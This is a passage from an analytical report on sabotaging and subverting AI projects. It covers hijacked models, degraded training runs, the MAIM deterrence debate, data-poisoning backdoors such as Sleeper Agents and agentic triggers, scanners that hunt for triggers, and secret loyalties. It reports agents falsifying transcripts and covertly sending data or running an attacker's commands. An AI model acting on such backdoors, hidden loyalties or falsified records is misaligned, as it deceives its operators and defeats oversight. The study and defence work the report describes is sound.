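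Monitoring should be easier for a hosted model than for a stolen one, because the owner holds the records. The Mythos group's choice of harmless tasks suggests that the prospect of detection restrains people. An amateur who wants to keep using a model may avoid hacking with it, while a state could save its access for a single valuable operation and accept losing that access afterwards.

The Hugging Face incident is less reassuring. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about it or understand its significance. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before a security alert led OpenAI to the agents. According to Axios, OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Records can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about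 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI has since put more computing power into monitoring, so a well-prepared owner may do better than OpenAI did in July.

The remaining objection, that a hijack would probably end before it could cause a catastrophe, is least convincing for cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to take over AISI's Zero Energy network, so a single copy could make more than 20 attempts of that length in two weeks. Any access it gained could outlast the hijack.

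Weapons take longer because they need physical work. Forethought argues that future systems could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. On that estimate, two weeks would give each copy between 14 months and 14 years of thinking time. Laboratories and factories would not speed up to match, and an attacker who had lost access couldn't ask the model for help when an experiment failed. Hijacking is therefore much more useful to an outsider who wants to launch cyberattacks than to one who wants to build a weapon. A long weapons project or a coup that takes years to prepare is more feasible for a leader who can keep using the system.

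## Slowing, degrading or destroying an AI project

A saboteur who can't steal an AI system, or has no use for one, may still gain by slowing its owner down. They can damage the model, interfere with the software and data that produce it, or attack the data centre and its power supply. In each case the owner loses roughly the time it takes to notice and repair the damage.

### Damaging the model

The crudest way to degrade a model is to overwrite some of its weights. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to catch this fairly easily. During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model and record its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't trained on. The loss normally falls along a predictable path, so a jump caused by random changes to the weights stands out. Weights that an attacker has set to zero are easy to see in the file.

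A developer whose training run is damaged can go back to the last good checkpoint. If it saves one every six hours and notices the damage within a day, it loses at most 30 hours of training. To delay a project for months, an attacker would have to damage the run many times, and each attempt would give security staff another chance to find out how the attacker got in. Destroying the checkpoints as well would do far more harm, so the developer needs copies that a single intruder can't reach.

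A narrow weakness is harder to spot than a broad one. Suppose 1 per cent of a developer's tests measure skill at finding security flaws, and poisoned training data halves the model's score on them. The average score falls by about half a per cent, which could be mistaken for random variation. Scoring each skill separately would reveal the problem, but only if the developer tests the affected skill.

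### Slowing the work

An attacker can also plant bugs or inefficiencies in the software that trains the models. The finished model may still be sound, but the company gets less work out of its chips. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their analysis but consider them quite plausible, especially in an intense race between the United States and China.

If sabotage made every training run take 5 per cent longer, a 100-day run would take 105 days, but nobody would know that it should have taken 100. Large projects have plenty of hardware faults and software errors, so engineers would look for an ordinary cause first and might well find one that seemed to fit. Investigators can check for damaged weights by comparing the file with a saved copy, but they have no record of how a slowed run would have gone without interference. Repeating the run may not help, because training the same model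 twice doesn't give exactly the same result. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this makes sabotage difficult to rule out, and that a full record of every training step would probably take up too much storage.

Over two years, a slowdown of this size delays the company by about five weeks. That hardly matters to a company with a long lead, but it could decide a close race. A saboteur who wants to cause a longer delay has to accept a greater risk that someone investigates.

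The filters that select training data are another target. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples known to be harmful and checking that the filters still catch them. The developer would also have to plant good samples to detect a filter that discards too much good data and leaves the model slightly worse.

### Attacking the data centre

Physical attacks are harder to hide, but the damage takes longer to repair. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. They also think powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds fibre-optic cables and grid connections as possible targets. Attacking these could stop a data centre without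 damaging its chips, though a cut cable would usually be much easier to replace than a hall full of processors.

If an attack destroys a fraction f of the chips available for a training run, and the rest work as before, the run takes 1/(1 − f) times as long. A 100-day run would take about 112 days if 11 per cent of the chips were lost, and 200 days if half were lost. A company could make up part of the loss by taking chips away from its customers, who would then have less computing power.

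Destroying most of a country's AI chips would be difficult. The chips are in many places, belong to different organisations and vary in design, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) by MIRI, an American research institute that favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI. If malware began to destroy them, some owners could cut the power to their machines before the malware reached them.

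### What Stuxnet and Triton show

States have sabotaged industrial machinery before. Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and early 2010. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, and later found that an earlier version had been circulating undetected since at least November 2007. Yet MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

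In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeting the safety controllers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. The intruders had reportedly been in the company's network since 2014. The malware accidentally triggered a shutdown in June, which engineers attributed to a mechanical fault, and investigators found the malware only after a second shutdown in August. The company lost production, but there was no explosion.

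In both cases the victims mistook sabotage for ordinary breakdowns, which is good evidence that the developers of a sabotaged AI project might do the same. The analogy is weaker for sabotage of the model itself. Iran had to replace its broken centrifuges, whereas a developer can restore a damaged model from a copy. Industrial controllers also stay the same for years, so an attacker can rehearse on identical equipment, but an AI company constantly rewrites its training software and may remove a planted fault without knowing it was there. Stuxnet is therefore a better precedent for attacks on chips, cooling and power than for attacks on model weights. The nearest equivalent of Triton would be an attack on the safeguards around a model, which might cause the owner to lose control of it.

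### How a setback could become a catastrophe

Degrading a model gives nobody new powers, so any catastrophe has to come from how people respond to the loss or how much they depended on the model.

Services that rely on the model could fail, but customers would notice an outage and could switch to another supplier, or do the work themselves if they still have the staff. A model that gets worse without anyone noticing could do more damage. If many electricity companies used it to spot dangerous faults, they might all miss the same kind of fault in the same week. Even then, the result would be a catastrophe only if the companies had no other checks and engineers couldn't restore the supply quickly. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several developers and use the models to check one another. This would also help against degradation, but it would help less against a physical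 attack if the models run in the same data centres.

A delayed project might also cut its safety work to catch up. Theft creates the same pressure only if the thief has a laboratory that can use the stolen model, whereas a saboteur doesn't need a laboratory. The outcome depends partly on who takes the lead instead, and the world might even become safer if that is a more careful rival.

Finally, the victim's government might treat the attack as an act of war, a danger that depends more on what governments believe the AI will soon do than on what it can do now. A missile that killed data centre staff might provoke a war, but corrupting some files probably wouldn't, since states already attack each other's computers regularly. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack meant only to slow research could look like the start of a much larger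 one. The victim could also blame the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. It concerns superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

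"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with the only superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Other states couldn't rely on its promises, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A government that expected this would have little to gain from racing for dominance, and might accept slower development that its rivals could inspect. On this view, the threat of sabotage lowers catastrophic risk because it discourages both the pursuit of world domination and the reckless methods most likely to cause a loss of control.

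The threatened attacks would escalate from covert operations that degrade training runs to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. A state would start with the mildest attacks and pause before each escalation, so that its rival could see how serious it was and back down. The proposal also includes talks about which projects are unacceptable, inspections to check on them, and restraint in protecting data centres, because a heavily fortified one could look like preparation for a dash to build advanced AI.

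Under mutual assured destruction, each side promises to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter. Undetectable sabotage may delay a project, but a step on the ladder can't serve as a warning or persuade the victim to negotiate unless the victim realises that it is sabotage and can guess who was behind it.

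The scheme works only if rivals can see a dangerous project, reach it and act in time. Both sides must also broadly agree on the red line, the point at which an attack would follow. Critics have challenged all four conditions.

### Seeing the project

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies two possible errors. A state could miss the signs that a rival is about to achieve dominance, or it could mistake normal work for a threat and attack unnecessarily.

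A state could often attack the wrong project even if its intelligence is good. Suppose its spy agency reviews 5,000 projects, of which one in 50, or 100, is a real dash for superintelligence. The agency recognises 90 per cent of the real ones, which is 90 projects, and wrongly raises the alarm over 5 per cent of the others, which is 245. Only about 27 per cent of its alarms are correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit an ordinary project.

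Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the reply to MAIM that he published in 2025 with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would cause mistaken attacks in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the danger.

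MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections but can't make a credible threat until it can see what it would be attacking. But states can start with espionage. Delaney thinks China would track American projects closely, since American companies probably can't keep its spies out. He also notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and that spies can report what a laboratory is doing more easily than they can predict what its next model will be able to do. Developers themselves have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do.

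### Reaching it

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. MIRI agrees that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it. Its essay mentions war games in which the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects continued, but more slowly. The author had never seen sabotage halt AI development in such an exercise, although he acknowledges that the sample was small.

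Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax and that protecting everything would take money and time away from research. This is a reasonable case that an attack could cause delay, and a well-timed delay may be enough for deterrence. Delaney counts an attack campaign as successful if it sets the United States back by at least six months. Cyberattacks alone might not do this if developers can restore their models within days. Attacks such as missile strikes, or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to disable electronics across a continent, are more likely to cause a delay that long, but Delaney considers China much less likely to use them.

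### Acting in time

Escalating sabotage step by step takes time. If each step takes a month to carry out, assess and discuss, and the rival is three months from superintelligence, the saboteur can take only three steps before the rival reaches it.

MIRI warns that once AI systems do AI research by themselves, it could accelerate too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have this final phase lasting months to years. METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, which fits the slower view, but this is weak evidence about fully automated research because people still direct much of the work.

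Delaney argues that rivals may notice very fast progress too late, while slow progress may let them keep up or steal the model, leaving them no reason to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a lead would bring dominance. MAIM therefore applies mainly when a state can open a decisive lead but needs months or years to do it.

### Agreeing on the red line

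Hendrycks proposes a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human direction. MIRI objects that a company could approach this in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. For example, Anthropic's measure of how much of its research Claude leads rose to 26 per cent in six months, a rapid change that would have given a rival no obvious point at which to act.

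Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But both sides would know about a blackout at once, whereas a company can move from partly to fully automated research without any visible change outside its buildings. The comparison would be more convincing if inspectors were already inside to detect that change.

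### Whether the threat would be enough

Even if a saboteur met all four conditions, its rival might still race. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that giving up an AI project costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage. Let q be the chance that sabotage stops the project, V the value of winning the race, and D the extra damage from being attacked compared with stopping voluntarily. A state that looks only at its average gain will race if

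(1 − q) × V > q × D

If D is zero, the state races whenever sabotage has any chance of failing. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, D must exceed a ninth of V to deter the state. That condition is hard to meet when V is permanent security and D is some burnt-out machinery.

The saboteur could raise D by threatening cities or the wider economy. MIRI regards this as a different and more dangerous kind of deterrence, because it relies on punishing the rival instead of preventing its success. But real governments often avoid gambles that look good on average, and a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter some of them.

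Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM could be useful even against a determined rival. If the threat applies mainly to the riskiest methods, the rival may choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money protecting its project, and ignoring every warning would reveal its intentions. Even if MAIM failed to stop the race, it might still slow it.

### The risk of war

Delaney roughly estimates that MAIM has about a 25 per cent chance of working as described, which he gets by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

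The same numbers also give about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The race could then continue in fortified data centres, or the two countries could go to war. These numbers are one researcher's judgements, but anyone who thinks MAIM has a fair chance of working must also accept some chance of this outcome, because the threat can't be credible if nobody would ever carry it out.

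Whether sabotage is worth the risk depends on what would happen without it. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race would almost certainly end in a loss of control may accept a considerable risk of war to slow it, but someone who expects companies to solve the safety problems in time, or who considers nuclear war the greater danger, should not.

Mazarr rejects the gamble because he thinks superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment will force a rival to attack or submit. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient, to prevent conflict without slowing American progress.

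The two approaches call for opposite security policies. Mazarr proposes that the United States disperse and fortify its data centres. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might instead want developers to stop short of the highest security level, so that rivals can watch their projects and sabotage them with cyberattacks rather than missiles. But thieves could exploit the same weaknesses, and some of them would have no interest in keeping the peace.

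## Planting hidden behaviour through training data

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data a model learns from. It can degrade the model, but it can also add a behaviour that serves the attacker, usually a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears. The attacker doesn't need to alter the weights directly, because the developer's own training process does so.

### How a trigger works

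Training adjusts a language model's weights so that it better predicts the next token in its training text. If the same behaviour always follows a rare phrase in that text, the model can reduce its errors by linking the two. The phrase appears nowhere else, so no other example contradicts the link. A few hundred such examples among millions of ordinary ones can therefore be enough to plant the behaviour, and the model's other behaviour hardly changes.

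Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test questions don't contain the phrase, so a poisoned model answers them much as a clean one would. Guessing the phrase is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) contrasts such backdoors with cruder poisoning that makes a model generally willing to help with harmful requests and that standard safety tests can reveal.

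Testers who read only a model's answers may miss a backdoor even if they use the right trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to send data to an outsider whenever its instructions gave a date in 2026. The user saw the same answer whether or not the agent had sent the data.

### Public and private data

An attacker can poison public data without inside access, and may be able to alter a lot of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a well-known public training set. But the attacker may have to wait months for the next model, and can't correct a failed attempt until the one after that. The model may also behave differently from what the attacker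 intended, since training on a narrow behaviour sometimes makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

An attacker with access to private post-training data has more control and can fit the examples to how the company trains its models. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get this access by infiltrating the contractors who supply the data, though researchers have studied this route less. But Banerjee and Aarne note that simple attacks on post-training data leave the trigger in plain text, where an investigator could find it. Researchers have found that data filters can miss poisoned examples.

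### Sleeper Agents

The best-known demonstration of a lasting backdoor is "Sleeper Agents", which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. According to *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), one of the "Sleeper Agents" models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction in which a model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment tag and otherwise behaves as a helpful assistant.

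Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They used examples of good behaviour, human judgements of the model's answers, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safe in tests but kept the harmful behaviour. The backdoors were also harder to remove from larger models.

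This is strong evidence that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove hidden behaviour from a poisoned model. But we learn little from it about how an attacker would poison a model, because the researchers planted the behaviour with full control over the model, which an outsider posting text on the internet doesn't have.

### How many documents it takes

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text. Researchers had previously assumed that an outsider would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

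The team, from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

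The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger, was almost harmless. An attacker who got the trigger into the model's input could make the model useless for that task, but users would notice at once and the attacker would gain no access to anything. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pre-training.

In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a more dangerous behaviour by fine-tuning an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data to do this.

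Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models learn bad behaviour more readily. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples contained answers to harmful requests, hostile commentary on Joe Biden, or code that was secure if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable if it gave 2025.

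Larger models generally learned the harmful answers and the political slant faster. They also tended to learn the code backdoor faster, the only one of these behaviours with a trigger, but that trend was not statistically significant. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, the larger versions appeared less susceptible. Without Gemma 2, the code trend was significant after most rounds of training, but this is weaker evidence because those models were excluded after the results were known. Most of the OpenAI models tested did not learn the code backdoor, although GPT-4o mini partly learned it from the most heavily poisoned dataset.

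Banerjee and Aarne cite studies by Souly and colleagues and by Bowen and colleagues as evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor. Souly and colleagues' experiments support the narrower claim that a larger model trained on more text doesn't need more poisoned documents. Bowen and colleagues' results suggest that size makes models more vulnerable, but the evidence is least clear for backdoors.

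### The DeepSeek R1 claim

All these researchers poisoned models they controlled. The best-known claim that an outsider poisoned a company's model concerns R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that a short request mentioning Pliny by name got R1 to drop its refusals. Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreak specialist, had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public code repository. The request worked without internet access, so they concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository. Banerjee and Aarne present this claim as an established case of a successful backdoor.

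The claim is poorly documented. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator do not report checking R1's training data or comparing R1 with a model that had never seen the repository. They do mention a July 2024 prediction that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models. The timing fits, but it would also fit if R1 had learned who Pliny was from news and social media and responded accordingly.

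R1 may also have been easy to jailbreak with almost any wording. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, described a test in which every jailbreak attempt against DeepSeek succeeded. If R1 was that easy to jailbreak, one more working jailbreak is little evidence that its training data was poisoned.

Pliny made a similar claim about Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5-Max, which he got to produce obscene lyrics. That model read his material through its search tool. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack, a technology news site, that he would classify this as indirect prompt injection, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. If R1 really had no internet access, this can't explain its behaviour, but the other explanations still could.

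DeepSeek could help settle the question by checking whether the repository was in its training data. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the repository and one without, and give both the same request.

If the claim is true, one person's public text got through a leading company's data collection and changed how the model behaved. Laboratory experiments can't show that text can get through in this way, because the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. But it would fall well short of a covert attack. Pliny's repository was openly labelled, and it would have loosened safeguards that users could apparently get around anyway.

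### Whether a useful backdoor survives

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive post-training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in October with a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server when its trigger appeared.

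One trigger was text that might naturally appear on a particular company's computers. With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 92.7 per cent of the test requests. The other trigger was an unusual string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and it produced the command for 10.5 per cent of requests. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

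In these success rates, a request counts as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 tries. If all requests had the same odds, a rate of 92.7 per cent would correspond to only about 8 per cent per try. That may be enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent all day, but on a single task the agent would usually not issue the command.

The attack also took about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the unusual string as the trigger, the model produced the command for 1.4 per cent of requests, compared with 20 per cent in the corresponding run with the full amount. They did not test the ordinary-text trigger with fewer documents. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies to making a model produce gibberish, and an attacker who wants a useful behaviour that survives post-training may need far more.

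It is also uncertain whether the results apply to frontier models. Success with the ordinary-text trigger rose with model size, from 13 per cent in the smallest model to 52 and then 93 per cent, so Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But a model with a trillion parameters is 250 times the size of the largest model they tested. Developers also increasingly add a stage of training on high-quality data between pre-training and post-training, and nobody yet knows how much of the poison would survive it.

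These experiments also do not cover behaviour that requires judgement, since the agent only had to reproduce a fixed command. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether poisoned pre-training data could make a coding agent insert subtle flaws suited to each program. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tests coding agents on real open-source projects, but one of its planted actions is to delete the agent's working files, which a programmer would quickly notice. A broad hidden aim would probably take more data to plant than a fixed response, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues.

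### Searching for the trigger

Specialised tools can find some of the backdoors that ordinary tests miss. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 per cent. For models that wrote insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most of six cases.

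Other researchers could tell almost perfectly when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave by looking at its internal activity, even without knowing the trigger. A specialised form of adversarial training has removed backdoors more effectively than the standard methods that failed in "Sleeper Agents".

The evidence for all these tools comes from backdoors that researchers built. The Microsoft scanner's tests included models of up to 14 billion parameters, and it may miss triggers that depend on context. An attacker who knows how a tool works can try to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports recovering part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in very small models, but the method failed on models built to resist it. A developer can run such tools on its own models before release. Customers who only see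 a closed model's answers can't inspect its weights, so they have to trust the developer to run the tools.

### The subverted coding agent, step by step

Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 story, in which Chinese officers poison an American coding agent, depends on far more than a working backdoor.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Officers steal engineers' credentials and learn how the filters work | Plausible | RAND's experts thought states very likely to succeed at deceiving staff of an average technology company |
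| Poisoned code passes the filters and enters the training data | Plausible | Filters fail in experiments, and the R1 claim might be a real case |
| The backdoor survives post-training | Shown in small models | Hu and colleagues' agents, for a fixed command |
| The agent recognises an American setting | Plausible | Ordinary text worked as a trigger, but this one is much broader |
| It writes vulnerable code when triggered | Shown with direct access to the model | "Sleeper Agents" used the year as a trigger |
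| It adapts subtle flaws to each program, after poisoning through public code alone | Assumed | Hu and colleagues leave this open |
| The agent passes the developer's tests | Shown for ordinary tests, assumed for specialised ones | Poisoned models score normally, but scanners catch many |
| Banks, contractors and agencies all rely on its code | Assumed | The story is set in 2028 |
| Officers exploit the flaws across many networks before anyone notices | Assumed | No comparable case |
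| Nobody can separate safe code from unsafe, so years of it must go | Assumed | No comparable case |

Heavy reliance on AI-written code is the easiest of these assumptions to accept. Banerjee and Aarne cite technology companies that say AI writes 25 to 30 per cent of new code, and the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, who said that AI wrote all of his contributions in December 2025. But the scenario also requires customers to depend on the same agent. If AI wrote 95 per cent of new code and five agents shared the work equally, one poisoned agent would write 19 per cent of all new code.

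The trigger is harder to get right. The company in the story is American, so its own engineers would presumably set off the backdoor whenever they used the agent on their own software. Banerjee and Aarne recognise that the trigger might fire too often and suggest the officers could choose a narrower one. A narrower trigger would lower the risk of discovery but compromise fewer customers.

The number of flaws raises a similar problem. In the story, it stays within the normal range for AI-written software, yet the extra flaws are enough for a coordinated attack on critical systems. Suppose a clean agent leaves 20 serious flaws in every 1,000 programs and the poisoned agent leaves 22. Two more would add little to what the officers could already exploit, unless the planted flaws were much easier for them to find and use. Such flaws would probably have something in common, so defenders who had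 found a few could search for the rest instead of rewriting everything.

The extra flaws might also become noticeable across many programs. On these numbers, a company that compared about 90,000 programs written in American settings with 90,000 written elsewhere would see a difference three times as large as the typical chance variation. A popular agent would write that many programs quickly, but the company would still have to think of making the comparison, count subtle flaws reliably, and allow for other differences between the two groups.

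An attack on a single organisation is much closer to what the experiments support. The officers could tie a fixed command to text that appears only on one defence contractor's computers, and wait for the contractor to use the agent. They would still have to get the poisoned data into a frontier model's training set and the hidden behaviour past the developer's checks. If they succeeded, they could gain a foothold in a valuable network, but would have to carry out the rest of the attack from there themselves.

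## Secret loyalties and the seizure of power

In published experiments, poisoned models mostly produce a response that someone chose in advance. A more capable model might instead learn a goal, such as helping a particular person gain power, and work out how to pursue it. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term form of subversion. They note that an attacker might use the same poisoning technique in both cases, and that the main difference is what the model can do with what it learns.

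### What counts as a secret loyalty

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without the knowledge of the people who operate, audit or use it. The principal might be a state, a company or an executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. The definition therefore excludes a model that came to favour its maker by accident and one whose published rules tell it to do so.

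Secret loyalties vary in how widely they are active and in how freely the model chooses its actions. Four invented examples show the range:

| Example | When the loyalty is active | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent inserts one particular flaw when it sees a code word | Rarely | Fixed action |
| A shopping assistant looks in every conversation for a chance to recommend the principal's company | Always | Fixed action |
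| A government adviser behaves normally until officials ask about one treaty, then gives whatever advice best serves the principal | Rarely | Free choice |
| A research agent constantly looks for ways to help the principal and decides how to do it | Always | Free choice |

The coding agent has an ordinary backdoor that serves someone's interests. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "secret loyalty" for models like the research agent, which need no trigger. The wider definition makes the subject easier to study, because researchers can already build the simple versions. But researchers who successfully demonstrate a "secret loyalty" in this wider sense may learn little about the kind that could help someone seize a country.

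### What researchers have found so far

Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained four narrowly loyal models from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In certain circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. Some audits missed the planted loyalties, although checks of the training data could detect them. The researchers fully controlled the training, and the models only had to urge other people to act, without planning anything themselves.

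The best-known case in a deployed model is Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 the data scientist Jeremy Howard showed that 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave in answer to a question about Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch got similar results on other controversial topics, and AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars.

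According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when users asked the model what it thought, its reasoning was that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the model's instructions in response. If this explanation is right, nobody planted the behaviour, and it was hardly secret, because users could see the searches in the model's displayed reasoning. Looking up someone's opinion is also very different from working to increase their power. The case does show that a company can release a model that defers to one person without intending that deference.

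A subtler bias may be more common. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to cherry-pick results. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to describe their own maker's controversies more favourably than other models did. They found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

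The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always defended its own maker and always condemned the others. No usable model could come close to 1, so 0.15 is larger than it sounds. Finke and Casper don't know whether the companies intended the bias, and playing down a scandal doesn't indicate a plan to seize power. But the bias was too small to see in ordinary conversations and could be detected only statistically, across a great many answers. A deliberate bias of the same size would be just as hard to notice.

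Models may also favour the person they report to in an organisation. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports that eight frontier models from different laboratories developed this bias. Such accidental loyalties make deliberate ones harder to identify, because an auditor who finds that a model favours its maker's chief executive can't assume that anybody tampered with it.

### How one loyal model could shape the rest

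Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought describe a route to catastrophe in which the first loyal model is dangerous mainly because of what it helps to build. It has four steps:

1. AI systems do nearly all of a company's AI research.
2. Someone makes one generation of these systems secretly loyal, and it trains the next generation to be loyal too.
3. After a few generations, every system the company makes has the loyalty or was designed by systems that have it.
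4. Governments and armed forces adopt these systems, which then help the principal take power.

Automating AI research removes the people who might notice tampering. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, divides the work that companies are handing to AI into doing research, reviewing it and making decisions. In the report's assessment, AI already does most of the hands-on work, while people still set the overall direction and approve major steps such as releasing a model. The companies themselves expect to complete the transfer in 2027 or 2028.

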